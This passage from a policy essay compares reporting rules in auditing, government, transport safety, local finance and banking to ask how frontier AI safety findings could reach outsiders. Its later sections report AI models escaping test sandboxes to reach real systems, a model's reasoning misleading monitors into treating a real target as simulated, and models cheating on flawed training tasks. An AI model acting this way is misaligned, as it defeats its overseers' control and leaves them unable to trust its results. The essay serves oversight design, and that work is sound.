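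The National Audit Office leaned towards thinking officials were too timid. In 2016 it found that they were not using the power effectively and pointed to two expensive failures: a project to merge fire service control rooms and an £11.4 billion programme for health service computers, according to Accountancy Age's *NAO* (2016). It also noted that ministers wanted more say in choosing senior civil servants. An official who hopes for promotion therefore has a reason not to ask for a direction. Nobody centrally records the objections that officials raise and then drop. When an MP asked in 1999 how often permanent secretaries had formally dissented, the prime minister replied that the government kept no record unless a direction followed.

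Confidential directions are a smaller gap. HM Treasury told Parliament that the accounting officer must show them to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and the committee that oversees the department, and explain why they are secret and when that should end. Two people outside the government therefore know about them, but the public is not told, even in outline. When asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury replied in March 2026 that it does not publish that information (HM Treasury's *Ministerial Powers* (2026)).

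### Regulators who must answer in public

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other transport accidents, and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It cannot make anyone follow its advice. Its aviation recommendations mostly go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency within the Department of Transportation that writes the safety rules for airlines.

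Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to send a formal written response to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The response must say whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. It must include a timetable for any part the department will adopt and detailed reasons for any part it refuses. The Board publishes the recommendation and the response, then publicly grades the response as acceptable or unacceptable.

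The FAA's refusal to require child seats on planes shows why the reasons matter. Children under two can fly on a parent's lap, and the Board wanted them in their own restraints, particularly after a baby died in a crash at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. The FAA declined in 2005 because it calculated that parents who had to buy an extra ticket would often drive instead, and that more children would die on the roads than the seats would save in the air. The Board disagreed, but anyone who doubts the FAA's answer can check its assumptions about ticket prices and driving.

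The Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and has long reported that recipients act acceptably on just over 80% of them. That rate is high for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it is an imperfect measure of what the 90-day rule achieves, because the Board grades the responses itself and counts only recommendations it has closed. The figure also includes airlines, manufacturers and others with no legal duty to answer, who may comply because they fear lawsuits or because the advice is good.

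The deadline also applies only to replying, not to fixing the problem. In 1970, after two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, the Board began calling for technology that automatically stops a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress made it compulsory on the main lines in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people. Railways finished installing it at the end of 2020, so for most of those fifty years passengers travelled without it, even though the Board was receiving replies.

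Coroners in England and Wales can similarly demand a written response to their warnings. In both systems the warning usually follows a death, so the investigator rarely has to persuade anyone that the danger is real. That would be harder for an AI safety team whose evidence is an alarming test result.

### Finance officers who can stop spending

Every council in England and Wales must have a chief finance officer who is a qualified accountant. Under section 114 of the Local Government Finance Act 1988, this officer must issue a report if the council is about to spend money unlawfully, or if its spending in a financial year looks likely to exceed the money available to it. The officer consults two senior colleagues where practicable, but doesn't need anyone's permission to issue the report.

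Copies go to every councillor and to the council's outside auditor. From that day, a council that is running out of money may not make any new agreement that involves spending, unless the finance officer approves it as a way to improve the situation or stop it getting worse. Wages and existing contracts continue. The full council must meet within 21 days to decide whether it agrees with the report and what to do.

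The stop on spending ends on the first working day after the council finishes considering the report. If the councillors miss the 21-day deadline, the stop continues until they meet. Delay normally helps a decider who wants to avoid a warning, but here it keeps the council from spending. The councillors can also reject the report and resume spending, but their disagreement with their own finance officer is then on the record.

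Northamptonshire's finance officer issued a notice in February 2018, the first in nearly two decades. By the end of 2023 Croydon, Slough, Thurrock, Woking, Birmingham and Nottingham had also issued notices because they could not balance their budgets, and Croydon had done so three times. Central government usually responded by sending in commissioners to supervise the council. It replaced Northamptonshire's council with two new ones.

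These notices tend to come late. Woking announced in June 2023 that it faced a deficit of £1.2 billion, when its core funding for the year was about £16 million. A shortfall like that builds up over years of bad investments, and stopping new agreements for three weeks does little to reduce it. Finance officers hesitate to issue a notice partly because it brings national headlines about a bankrupt council. The government has also made notices easier to avoid by letting struggling councils borrow or sell assets to pay for daily services, and in February 2025 it agreed to such help for 30 councils.

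A notice can also be mistaken or overstated, and a false alarm can do more harm than it would under the other rules, where it would lead only to an awkward letter. Birmingham's September 2023 notice relied on an estimate that the council owed up to £760 million to women it had underpaid. Researchers at the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab later argued that the estimate was far too high and that the council had made deep cuts to services because of it.

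That disruption limits how often anyone can use an automatic stop. The hypothetical safety team described earlier produces 28 findings a year, 19 of them false alarms. If each finding stopped work for the full 21 days, the stops would total 84 weeks a year. Section 114 is workable because few councils run out of money.

### What each rule forces

The table sorts the five rules by what the decider can no longer avoid.

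| What the rule forces | Rule | Deadline | Record | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Section 10A | One business day for the board, then one for the auditor | About five reports a year | The auditor judges whether the conditions hold, and its client pays it |
| Notice | Seven-day letter | Seven calendar days | Rare | It goes through the agency head |
| A written reason | Ministerial direction | Before the money is spent | Fewer than three a year on average in the 2010s; 19 in 2020 | Officials may not dare to ask for one |
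| A public answer | Safety Board recommendation | 90 days | Recipients act acceptably on just over 80% | The answer may be no, or action may take decades |
| An automatic stop | Section 114 notice | Immediate; the council must meet within 21 days | Seven councils from 2018 to 2023 | It usually comes too late |

Suppose the safety officer in the water-plant example learns of the test result on Monday and wants to release the model on Friday. Under a rule like Section 10A, a regulator would know by Wednesday. A seven-day letter could arrive the Monday after the release. A rule modelled on ministerial directions would let her release the model on Friday only if she first signed a document overruling her team. A 90-day answer would come about three months too late to affect the release, though it might improve the next one. An automatic stop is the only one of these measures that would prevent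 the release, and it would last until the board had met.

Of these rules, requiring a written reason makes the least work for the company, because the decider writes nothing when she agrees with her team and very little when she has a good reason to disagree. If the company also had to send a copy outside the company, the rule would expose overrides that the companies' frameworks and the American state laws leave hidden.

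### What frontier AI lacks

These rules depend on institutions that mostly do not exist for AI, starting with a monitor that the company cannot refuse. A listed company that dislikes its auditor can change firms but cannot go without an audit, so Congress could give auditors a duty to report in Section 10A without worrying that companies would stop hiring them. An AI company can still decline to host evaluators, and may do so if they have a duty to report on it.

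Monitors also need legal protection. An auditor who writes to the SEC can't be privately sued over the report and risks a fine for staying silent. An evaluator at an AI company who sent a confidential finding to a regulator without permission might be breaking her contract, but she would break no law by staying silent, so her incentives favor silence. A contract with the company could give her permission to report, but it can't be used to fine her for collusion that benefits them both.

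A report's effect also depends on what its recipient can do. Atkinson's letter worked because a congressional committee could demand the complaint, and a Section 10A report matters because the SEC can investigate and punish the company. For frontier AI, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having such powers. In the United States, Congress could subpoena AI companies, but no law requires anyone to tell it when there is a finding to investigate.

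The Safety Board's arrangement requires two separate public bodies, an investigator that makes recommendations and a regulator that responds to them. The United States has neither for frontier AI. An evaluator such as METR could act as the investigator, but its recommendations would go to the AI company being evaluated, not to a regulator. A company's published refusal would still be useful. But the FAA can turn a good recommendation into a rule for every airline, while an AI company that accepts one binds only itself and may be at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't.

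Ministerial directions depend least on legislation. The procedure is in Treasury guidance, not a statute, so an AI company could copy most of it now. Its safety officer would sign a direction whenever she overruled a serious finding. The company would send a copy to its outside evaluator and publish the direction once the details were safe to disclose. A company could also write an automatic stop into its own rules, so that a release waits until the board has considered the safety team's objection.

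But a civil servant who lets a bad plan through without asking for a direction may have to explain that to the Public Accounts Committee at a public hearing on the National Audit Office's report. This gives even a nervous official a reason to ask. An AI company's safety team would face no such hearing, and the company could drop the procedure the first time it became inconvenient.

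## Does forcing findings out improve safety, or only produce more reports?

Counts of auditors' reports or ministerial directions show how often people used a rule, but not what would have happened without it. Experiments can come closer to measuring a rule's effect. In India, researchers randomly chose factories for changes in how their pollution auditors were hired and checked, then measured how honestly the auditors reported and how much the factories polluted.

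### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has had a required outward channel for pollution findings since 1996. Every year, factories that could pollute heavily must hire an outside auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. A factory that sends no report can lose its water and electricity, and an auditor who lies can lose the right to audit.

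The channel carried a lot of false information. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. At factories under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors presumably skipped some of them.

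The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' earned more.

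Under the usual rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year also reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings count for less. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories.

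Those factories faced the greatest risk of penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors recorded pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they recorded pollution above ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

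Both groups of factories already had to report. The experiment changed the auditors' independence and incentives, and that was enough to make the reports much more truthful. An AI law that required evaluators to send serious findings to a government office, but let companies choose their evaluators, could therefore produce many results just below the threshold for "serious".

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

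Paying evaluators from a central fund would probably achieve less in AI, because METR depends on companies for access, not money. The closest equivalent would be a legal right of access that a company could not withdraw. Random assignment would also be weaker, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and the same ones would keep returning to the same companies. Gujarat, by comparison, had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second.

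Repeating a test is in one way easier for AI models than for factories, because a second evaluator can run the water-plant test on exactly the same model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But many important findings are not simple measurements. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depended heavily on the choice of analysis, and a second evaluator could honestly choose a different one.

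### Complaints that nobody can trace

Some findings never reach an auditor because the employees who know about them are afraid to report them. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a way to protect such employees at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The firm's senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was, according to VoxDev, a development economics website. The researchers phoned 2,245 workers and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually.

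Some workers answered the questions directly, and their answers were recorded as given. For others, a computer randomly recorded a fixed share of "no" answers as "yes", a method called hard garbling.

Suppose 10 of 100 workers answer yes and 90 answer no, and the computer changes a fifth of the noes to yeses. That adds 18 yeses, for a total of 28. If a supervisor gets the records and sees a yes beside a worker's name, there is only a 10 in 28 chance that the worker complained, so the worker can plausibly say the computer changed her answer.

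The researchers can still estimate how many workers complained. If all 100 had said no, the computer would have recorded about 20 yeses. Each worker who says yes raises the expected total by 0.8 rather than 1, because a no would have had a 20% chance of being recorded as a yes anyway. With 28 yeses recorded, the estimate is (28 − 20) / 0.8 = 10 workers.

An older method asks people to toss a coin in private, then answer yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that in theory such methods work no better than asking directly. A frightened worker can ignore the coin and say no, and if most do, a yes becomes incriminating again. With hard garbling, the computer changes some noes to yeses, and she cannot stop it.

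The table shows the share of workers who reported each problem, after subtracting the computer's additions.

| | Direct question | Hard garbling | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | about 14% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | about 6% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | about 7% | 271% |

The researchers also tried building rapport with workers and leaving out which team they belonged to. Neither increased reporting, according to a later summary by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, also titled *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*.

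These results measure reporting, not harassment itself. The extra complaints are probably mostly true, since workers had good reason to hide real harassment when asked directly, but deniability also protects people who make false complaints. The experiment also doesn't show whether the firm's managers did anything about the harassment.

An outside evaluator could use the method to estimate how many of an AI company's staff think a model is unsafe, which would be more precise than the "many employees" in Axios's story. Suppose an evaluator surveys 200 staff, 30 of whom privately want to delay a release and would say so if they could do so safely. If the method garbles a fifth of the noes, the estimate would usually fall between 17 and 43, which is rough but useful. On a safety team of 12 with three worried members, it would usually fall between zero and six, which is almost useless.

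Hard garbling also can't convey a particular finding to anyone outside a company. It protects people by making each individual yes unreliable, but a memo about a water plant is useful because of its specific details, which may reveal who wrote it. An evaluator could at most learn from a survey that she should ask more questions.

### Warnings with no penalty for silence

Coroners in England and Wales investigate unexplained deaths. A coroner who discovers a risk of further deaths must send a report to whoever may have the power to reduce it, such as a hospital or a government department. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days. The Chief Coroner publishes most of the reports and replies, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*.

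Many recipients don't reply. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London, counted 1,495 reports with no response (28% of the total) and another 741 with only partial responses (14%), according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. About 58% received a full response, though the true share may be somewhat higher because the Chief Coroner doesn't publish every reply.

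Coroners cannot punish a recipient for not replying, ask further questions about a reply, or demand a progress report. So the 58% is the share of recipients who replied, not the share who fixed the problem. A hospital could reply on time, promise a review and never carry it out.

According to the law firm TLT, the Chief Coroner has had a policy since January 2025 meant to hold to account those who don't respond to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports. The judiciary now names them every six months. The latest list, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), came out on 30 June and gives each recipient and the date their reply was due. In 2012, under an earlier version of the rule, the Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* had already listed organisations that missed the deadline. Without response rates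 from before and after the new policy, it is hard to tell whether naming works.

Frontier AI companies would probably answer more often than the organisations that receive coroners' reports. Coroners have sent thousands of reports to many different organisations, and few people notice when one doesn't reply. If an evaluator published ten recommendations a year to OpenAI, journalists would soon notice any missing answers. But this pressure depends on the warning being public. When a finding is confidential, only the recipient knows whether the company has replied, so the recipient needs another way to insist on an answer.

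### How penalties can bury the useful reports

The obvious remedy is to fine people who fail to report. Governments have long done this to banks, which must report customers they suspect of laundering money. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, which became a journal article in 2011, explains how the fines can backfire:

1. The bank knows a lot about a transaction but can only send a short report. The government learns little more than that the bank was suspicious.
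2. The government fines the bank if it prosecutes a case that the bank didn't report. It doesn't fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer.
3. The bank can never be certain that a transaction is innocent. As the fine rises, it starts to report transactions that are probably fine.
4. If the bank reports everything, a report no longer tells investigators where to look. They are no better off than if the bank had reported nothing.

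An example with invented numbers shows how this depends on the size of the fine. A bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are money laundering. It can check each transaction for $1, and the check correctly classifies 90% of the laundering and 90% of the legitimate transactions. The check flags 1,080 transactions, 90 of which are laundering. Filing a report costs $50, and the government catches a tenth of the laundering that the bank doesn't report.

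| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Guilty transactions among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under about $7,000 | Doesn't check | 0 | 0 |
| $7,000 to $446,000 | Reports what the check flags | 1,080 | 90 (8%) |
| Over about $446,000 | Reports everything | 10,000 | 100 (1%) |

The upper limit comes from the 8,920 transactions that the check clears. Ten of them are laundering, so each has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering and a 0.011% chance of leading to a fine. If the fine exceeds about $446,000, the expected fine for not reporting one of these transactions is more than the $50 cost of reporting it.

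Takáts proposes lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $450 would raise the upper limit to about $4.5 million, because the bank would pay $500 to report a transaction it thought was innocent. He also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more. The bank would be more likely to face a fine, so a smaller one would be enough to make it do its job.

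American data fit his theory. The number of reports from banks rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines increased. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency that received the reports complained that banks were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything. But these are only national trends, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

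Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied 736 banks over two years, 325 of which were inspected. The inspected banks then filed about 18% more reports than similar banks that were not inspected. The increase came mainly after inspections that led to some action, from a reprimand to a fine. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), adds that some of the extra reports were useful to investigators.

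The inspectors didn't choose banks at random, so some other difference between the banks might explain part of the increase. The researchers work for the Bank of Italy, one of the two authorities whose inspections they assessed. Still, their result is compatible with Takáts's model, in which stronger incentives help until they become excessive, because Italy may not have reached that point.

An AI company has less reason than a bank to report too much, because it reports on its own product and every report could bring bad publicity or an investigation. A bank reports on its customers, so a false alarm does the bank little harm. Because there are only a few large AI companies, an agency could also read full memos and call the people who wrote them, though not if automated monitors sent it every alert.

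Evaluators' position is more like the banks'. If a government fined evaluators heavily for missing a danger but never for raising a false alarm, they would be wise to report every odd result. A better rule would punish people for hiding findings, not for failing to recognise them. Takáts assumes that nobody can reconstruct afterwards how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank. But a safety team's memo can show what the company knew, so a regulator could impose a large fine for withholding the memo without forcing the team to report everything it wondered about.

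Charging a fee for each report would be a bad idea because the companies that looked hardest for problems would pay the most, and a duty to report may already discourage companies from looking.

### How a duty to report can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, ask what happens when a company can choose whether to learn how dangerous its product is. They start with a company that isn't liable for the harm:

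1. Testing costs money, and the company doesn't know the result in advance.
2. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and, as in Dye's model, hide a bad one among companies that have no evidence.
3. If disclosure is mandatory, the company has to publish a bad result too, so a test is worth less to it. Not testing also becomes more comfortable, because buyers no longer suspect an untested company of hiding something.
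4. Fewer companies therefore test, and some good results that they would have published never exist.

Suppose 100 companies each have a 50% chance that their product is safe. A test costs $8 million for half of them and is too expensive for the rest. A company earns $70 million if it publishes a good result and $40 million if it publishes a bad one.

Under mandatory disclosure, a company earns $50 million if it doesn't test and an average of $55 million, before paying for the test, if it does. The test costs $8 million, which is more than the $5 million gain, so no company tests.

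Under voluntary disclosure, silent companies look worse because some are hiding bad results, and each earns about $46 million. A company that tests earns $70 million if the result is good, and can still earn $46 million by staying silent if it is bad. That averages $58 million, which is $12 million more than it would earn without testing, so 50 companies test. About 25 hide bad results and 25 publish good ones, so the public learns which 25 products are safe, whereas it would have learned nothing under the mandatory rule.

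Mandatory disclosure gives buyers all the information that companies have, but it can also discourage companies from testing. Either effect can be larger, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which, so they don't conclude that mandatory disclosure is worse. Their model also assumes that companies can't fix a product after testing it. In reality, a company that discovers a danger may repair it quietly, so discouraging tests could do more harm than the model implies.

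They themselves reply that if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should make them disclose the results. In practice, regulators don't know enough to control testing well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a rider who weighs 150 pounds (68 kg), but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products resist fire, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

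Strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm its product causes no matter how careful it was, would also help. Buyers who expect full compensation don't mind what a test shows, so the company loses no sales by disclosing a bad result. The company also wants to know the risk so it can set prices. Strict liability works less well for frontier AI, where a company would bear only part of the cost of a disaster.

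A duty to disclose findings would probably discourage AI companies from running some kinds of tests more than others. Companies have to measure what their models can do to sell them, and the skills a model would need to attack a water plant overlap with those that programmers pay for. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, so they might cut back more on that testing. Outside evaluators could do it instead, but a company that fears the results can give them less access.

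A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to test, and the testing rule has to cover how hard the company tries. If the true success rate in the water-plant test is 30%, a company that makes only three attempts has a 34% chance of seeing no successes. With twenty attempts, the chance is less than 0.1%. A rule can easily set the number of attempts, but it is harder to require staff to give the model good tools and clear instructions.

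Repeat measurements like those in Gujarat could help check a company's test results. An evaluator the company did not choose could repeat a random fifth of the company's tests without warning. If the company had reported no successes and the evaluator got six in twenty tries with the same model, the company would have to explain the difference.

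## What should trigger an outward report, and who should send it?

Even a company that tests its models rigorously and honestly needs a rule for which results must go to an outsider. If the decider chooses case by case, the loop stays closed. The rule needs a trigger, a condition that sets off a report and that the decider shouldn't be able to prevent easily. The trigger could be actual harm, a measurement crossing a set threshold, a disagreement between the monitor and the decider, or a deadline passing without a written answer.

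Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined how nine American industries report safety problems, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and rail. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- its goal, which may be to learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of people's rights
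- how far a danger must have progressed
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

Choosing a trigger mostly means deciding how far a danger must progress before a report is required. Wei and Heim distinguish a hazard inside a system, a situation that exposes the outside world to it, a near miss, and actual harm. The water-plant result is only a hazard, because the model has not left the company.

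### Waiting for harm

In the industries Wei and Heim studied, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. California's SB 53 mostly does the same. A death is hard to dispute, and people outside the company often notice it and can report it too. Reporting rules can also change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

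But if only major harm triggers an outward report, outsiders won't see most of the evidence. In one cited hospital study, fewer than 1% of the safety incidents that staff reported did major harm, and 82% did no harm.

A harm-based report can also be delayed because the company hasn't looked for harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, points out that the earliest of those incidents had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August Anthropic found another break-in, about seven months after it happened. A company that wanted to avoid reports could deliberately cause similar delays by rarely checking its logs.

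Reporting near misses would give earlier warning. Most industries that collect these reports rely on people to submit them voluntarily, and this works well in aviation. Since 1975, people in the industry have sent more than two million reports to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. But when the railway regulator copied the system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would also be reluctant, because they compete fiercely and dislike sharing technical details. Near-miss reporting for AI would therefore probably have to be mandatory, and companies would then argue about what counts as a near miss.

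### Crossing a threshold

A threshold on test results can trigger a report before anyone gets hurt. For example, a rule could require a report whenever a model succeeds in at least five of twenty attempts at the water-plant test.

The company can manipulate this trigger by changing how it runs the test. Suppose the model's true success rate is 30%. One honest run of twenty attempts has a 24% chance of producing four or fewer successes, which is below the threshold of five. If the company runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to 56%. The company can also give the model poor tools or lobby to raise the threshold to ten. A safety team that wanted a delay could cheat in the other direction by repeating the test until the model scored five.

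Vague thresholds are even easier to get around. Wei and Heim give the example of the American car safety regulator, which was unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers gave confusing answers and denied that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for exactly those problems. Precise wording can leave gaps too. Some states did not require companies to report a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies kept quiet even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

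### Disagreement and silence

Suppose the safety team thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will use the new model in an attack, and the safety officer thinks the chance is 0.1%. If a report were required only when the estimated chance was above 0.5%, they would have to settle whose estimate was right before they knew whether to send a report, and the safety officer would make that decision. If disagreement is the trigger, the team's written recommendation to delay for a month and the officer's written approval of Friday's release are enough to require a report, and someone who knew nothing about AI could see that they conflict.

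The decider's best way to avoid triggering a report is to get the team's recommendation changed so that no disagreement remains. Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation in this way before the Challenger launch. The rule should therefore apply to the first written recommendation, even if the team later withdraws it. A decider might also accept a recommendation in name only, for example by delaying for a week when the team recommended a month, so partial acceptance should count as disagreement too. It is harder to stop her from letting the team know, before it writes anything, which recommendations she would welcome.

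The monitor can also abuse this trigger. A safety team that fears blame could recommend a delay after every odd result, much as banks report customers they don't really suspect. The decider would then have to override the team constantly, and the recipient would struggle to tell which overrides mattered.

A deadline covers the case where the decider never rejects a finding but never replies to it either. Suppose the safety officer has five working days to answer a finding, after which a notice goes out. Whether she answered in time is again a matter of record, and doesn't depend on how dangerous the finding is. Her answer has to say whether she accepts the recommendation and why, so that she can't stop the clock by replying "under review". The clock should start when the team files the memo, not when she opens it, and should run out before any release. In the example, the team files its memo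 a week before the Friday release, so the full five days would end too late, on the day of the release. The team could manipulate this trigger by filing forty memos just before a holiday.

Disagreement and missed deadlines don't trigger a report if the monitor and the decider both wrongly believe that a finding is harmless. NASA came to accept damaged O-rings this way, and OpenAI's reviewers may have done something similar with the Tumbler Ridge account. In such cases, only actual harm or a crossed threshold can force a report. It makes sense to rely on disagreement and missed deadlines for most findings, and to add a few precise thresholds set by someone other than the company.

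| Trigger | Who could manipulate it, and how | What would limit this | Would the water-plant finding set it off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm has occurred | The company, by not checking its logs or by disputing the cause | Letting outsiders report harm too | No |
| A measurement crosses a threshold | The company, by weakening the test or reporting its lowest score; the safety team, by repeating the test | Having an outsider repeat some tests | Yes, if the threshold is five in twenty |
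| The monitor and the decider disagree | The decider, by getting the team to change its advice; the team, by objecting to everything | Counting the first written recommendation | Yes, once the safety officer approves the release |
| A deadline passes without an answer | The decider, with an empty reply; the team, by filing many findings at once | Requiring a yes or no with reasons | Only if the safety officer doesn't answer |

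Wei and Heim suggest that companies report severe incidents in phases, with a short report soon after discovery and the details later. Phased reporting suits disagreements and missed deadlines especially well, because a company can report either before anyone fully understands the finding.

### Too many alerts

The hypothetical safety team produces 28 findings a year, so it can write a memo about each. Automated monitors raise far more alerts. Suppose a company's AI agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and one of them is harmful. Suppose also that its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor would raise about 101 flags a day, or 37,000 a year. Fewer than one in a hundred would be real, so a government office that received them all would soon stop reading them.

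The company can have staff sort the flags first. Suppose they keep 95% of the real flags and only 2% of the false ones.

| Daily average | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 1 | 99,999 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Kept by staff | 0.86 | 2 | 30% |
| Dismissed by staff | 0.04 | 98 | 0.05% |

An outside office could easily read three flags a day, especially if nearly a third were real. But if the decider's staff sort the flags first, she regains control over what the office sees. If they dismissed every real flag, the office would still receive two a day and might not notice anything wrong.

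In practice, flags can outnumber serious incidents by even more. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, which the company had Claude review. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious, a rate of one serious incident per 2.3 million flags.

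Staff can also dismiss real flags without meaning to hide anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this happened with the company's training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. Automated monitors correctly flagged some tasks as flawed, for example because a model could get a high score by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

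### Checking the dismissed flags

An outsider can check the staff's work by reading a random sample of the flags they dismissed. If 5% of the dismissed flags were real, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But in the example, even if staff dismissed every real flag, only 0.9% of the dismissed flags would be real, and a sample of 60 would have a 42% chance of including one. To reach 95%, the outsider would have to read about 330 flags, or eleven a day for a month.

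The chance that a sample of 330 includes a real flag depends on how staff behave:

- 14% if they dismiss one real flag in twenty, as in the table
- 78% if they dismiss half of the real flags
- 95% if they dismiss all of them

Finding one real flag is about seven times as likely if staff are dismissing all the real flags as if they are making only the expected mistakes. It doesn't prove bad faith, but the outsider would have good reason to read more.

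She can read fewer flags if the monitor scores how suspicious each session looks. Suppose half of the real flags are in the top-scoring tenth. If staff dismissed all the real ones, about 4.5% of the flags in that tenth would be real, and a sample of about 65 would be enough. She should still read some low-scoring flags, or staff could hide real ones there without being caught.

An embedded evaluator could do this work. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine whether a company's staff properly review the flags its monitors raise and pass them on.

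Sampling the dismissed flags can't reveal what the monitor missed. In the example, it misses a tenth of harmful sessions, or about 36 a year. An AI model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors on its break-ins. In one of these, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness would have missed that case, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. A human checker could make the same mistake if she read the model's reasoning without the record of its actions.

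### Who should send it?

The head of the safety team usually understands a finding best and hears of it early. But she works for the company, and she may have to report her own boss's decision. Wei and Heim note that people often give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In a survey they cite, 72% of doctors would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Anonymity would not help her much, because only a few people could have written the water-plant memo. A strict duty to send a notice of every override would help more, because sending a required notice is not an accusation.

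An outside evaluator has less to fear from the safety officer, although the company may be able to end her access. Her main disadvantage is that she may never hear about the finding. Even so, her presence can make a company search more carefully. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, and realised that its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some. An evaluator would make a good backup sender. Under a rule like Section 10A, she would expect a copy of the safety lead's notice within a day and send her own if it did not arrive.

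An automatic system can send a report without an employee having to risk their career. It suits disagreements and deadlines because a simple program can compare a recommendation with a decision, or a due date with the calendar. The company could also set it to block a release until the recommendation and the decision are both on file, so that the safety officer couldn't settle a disagreement by phone.

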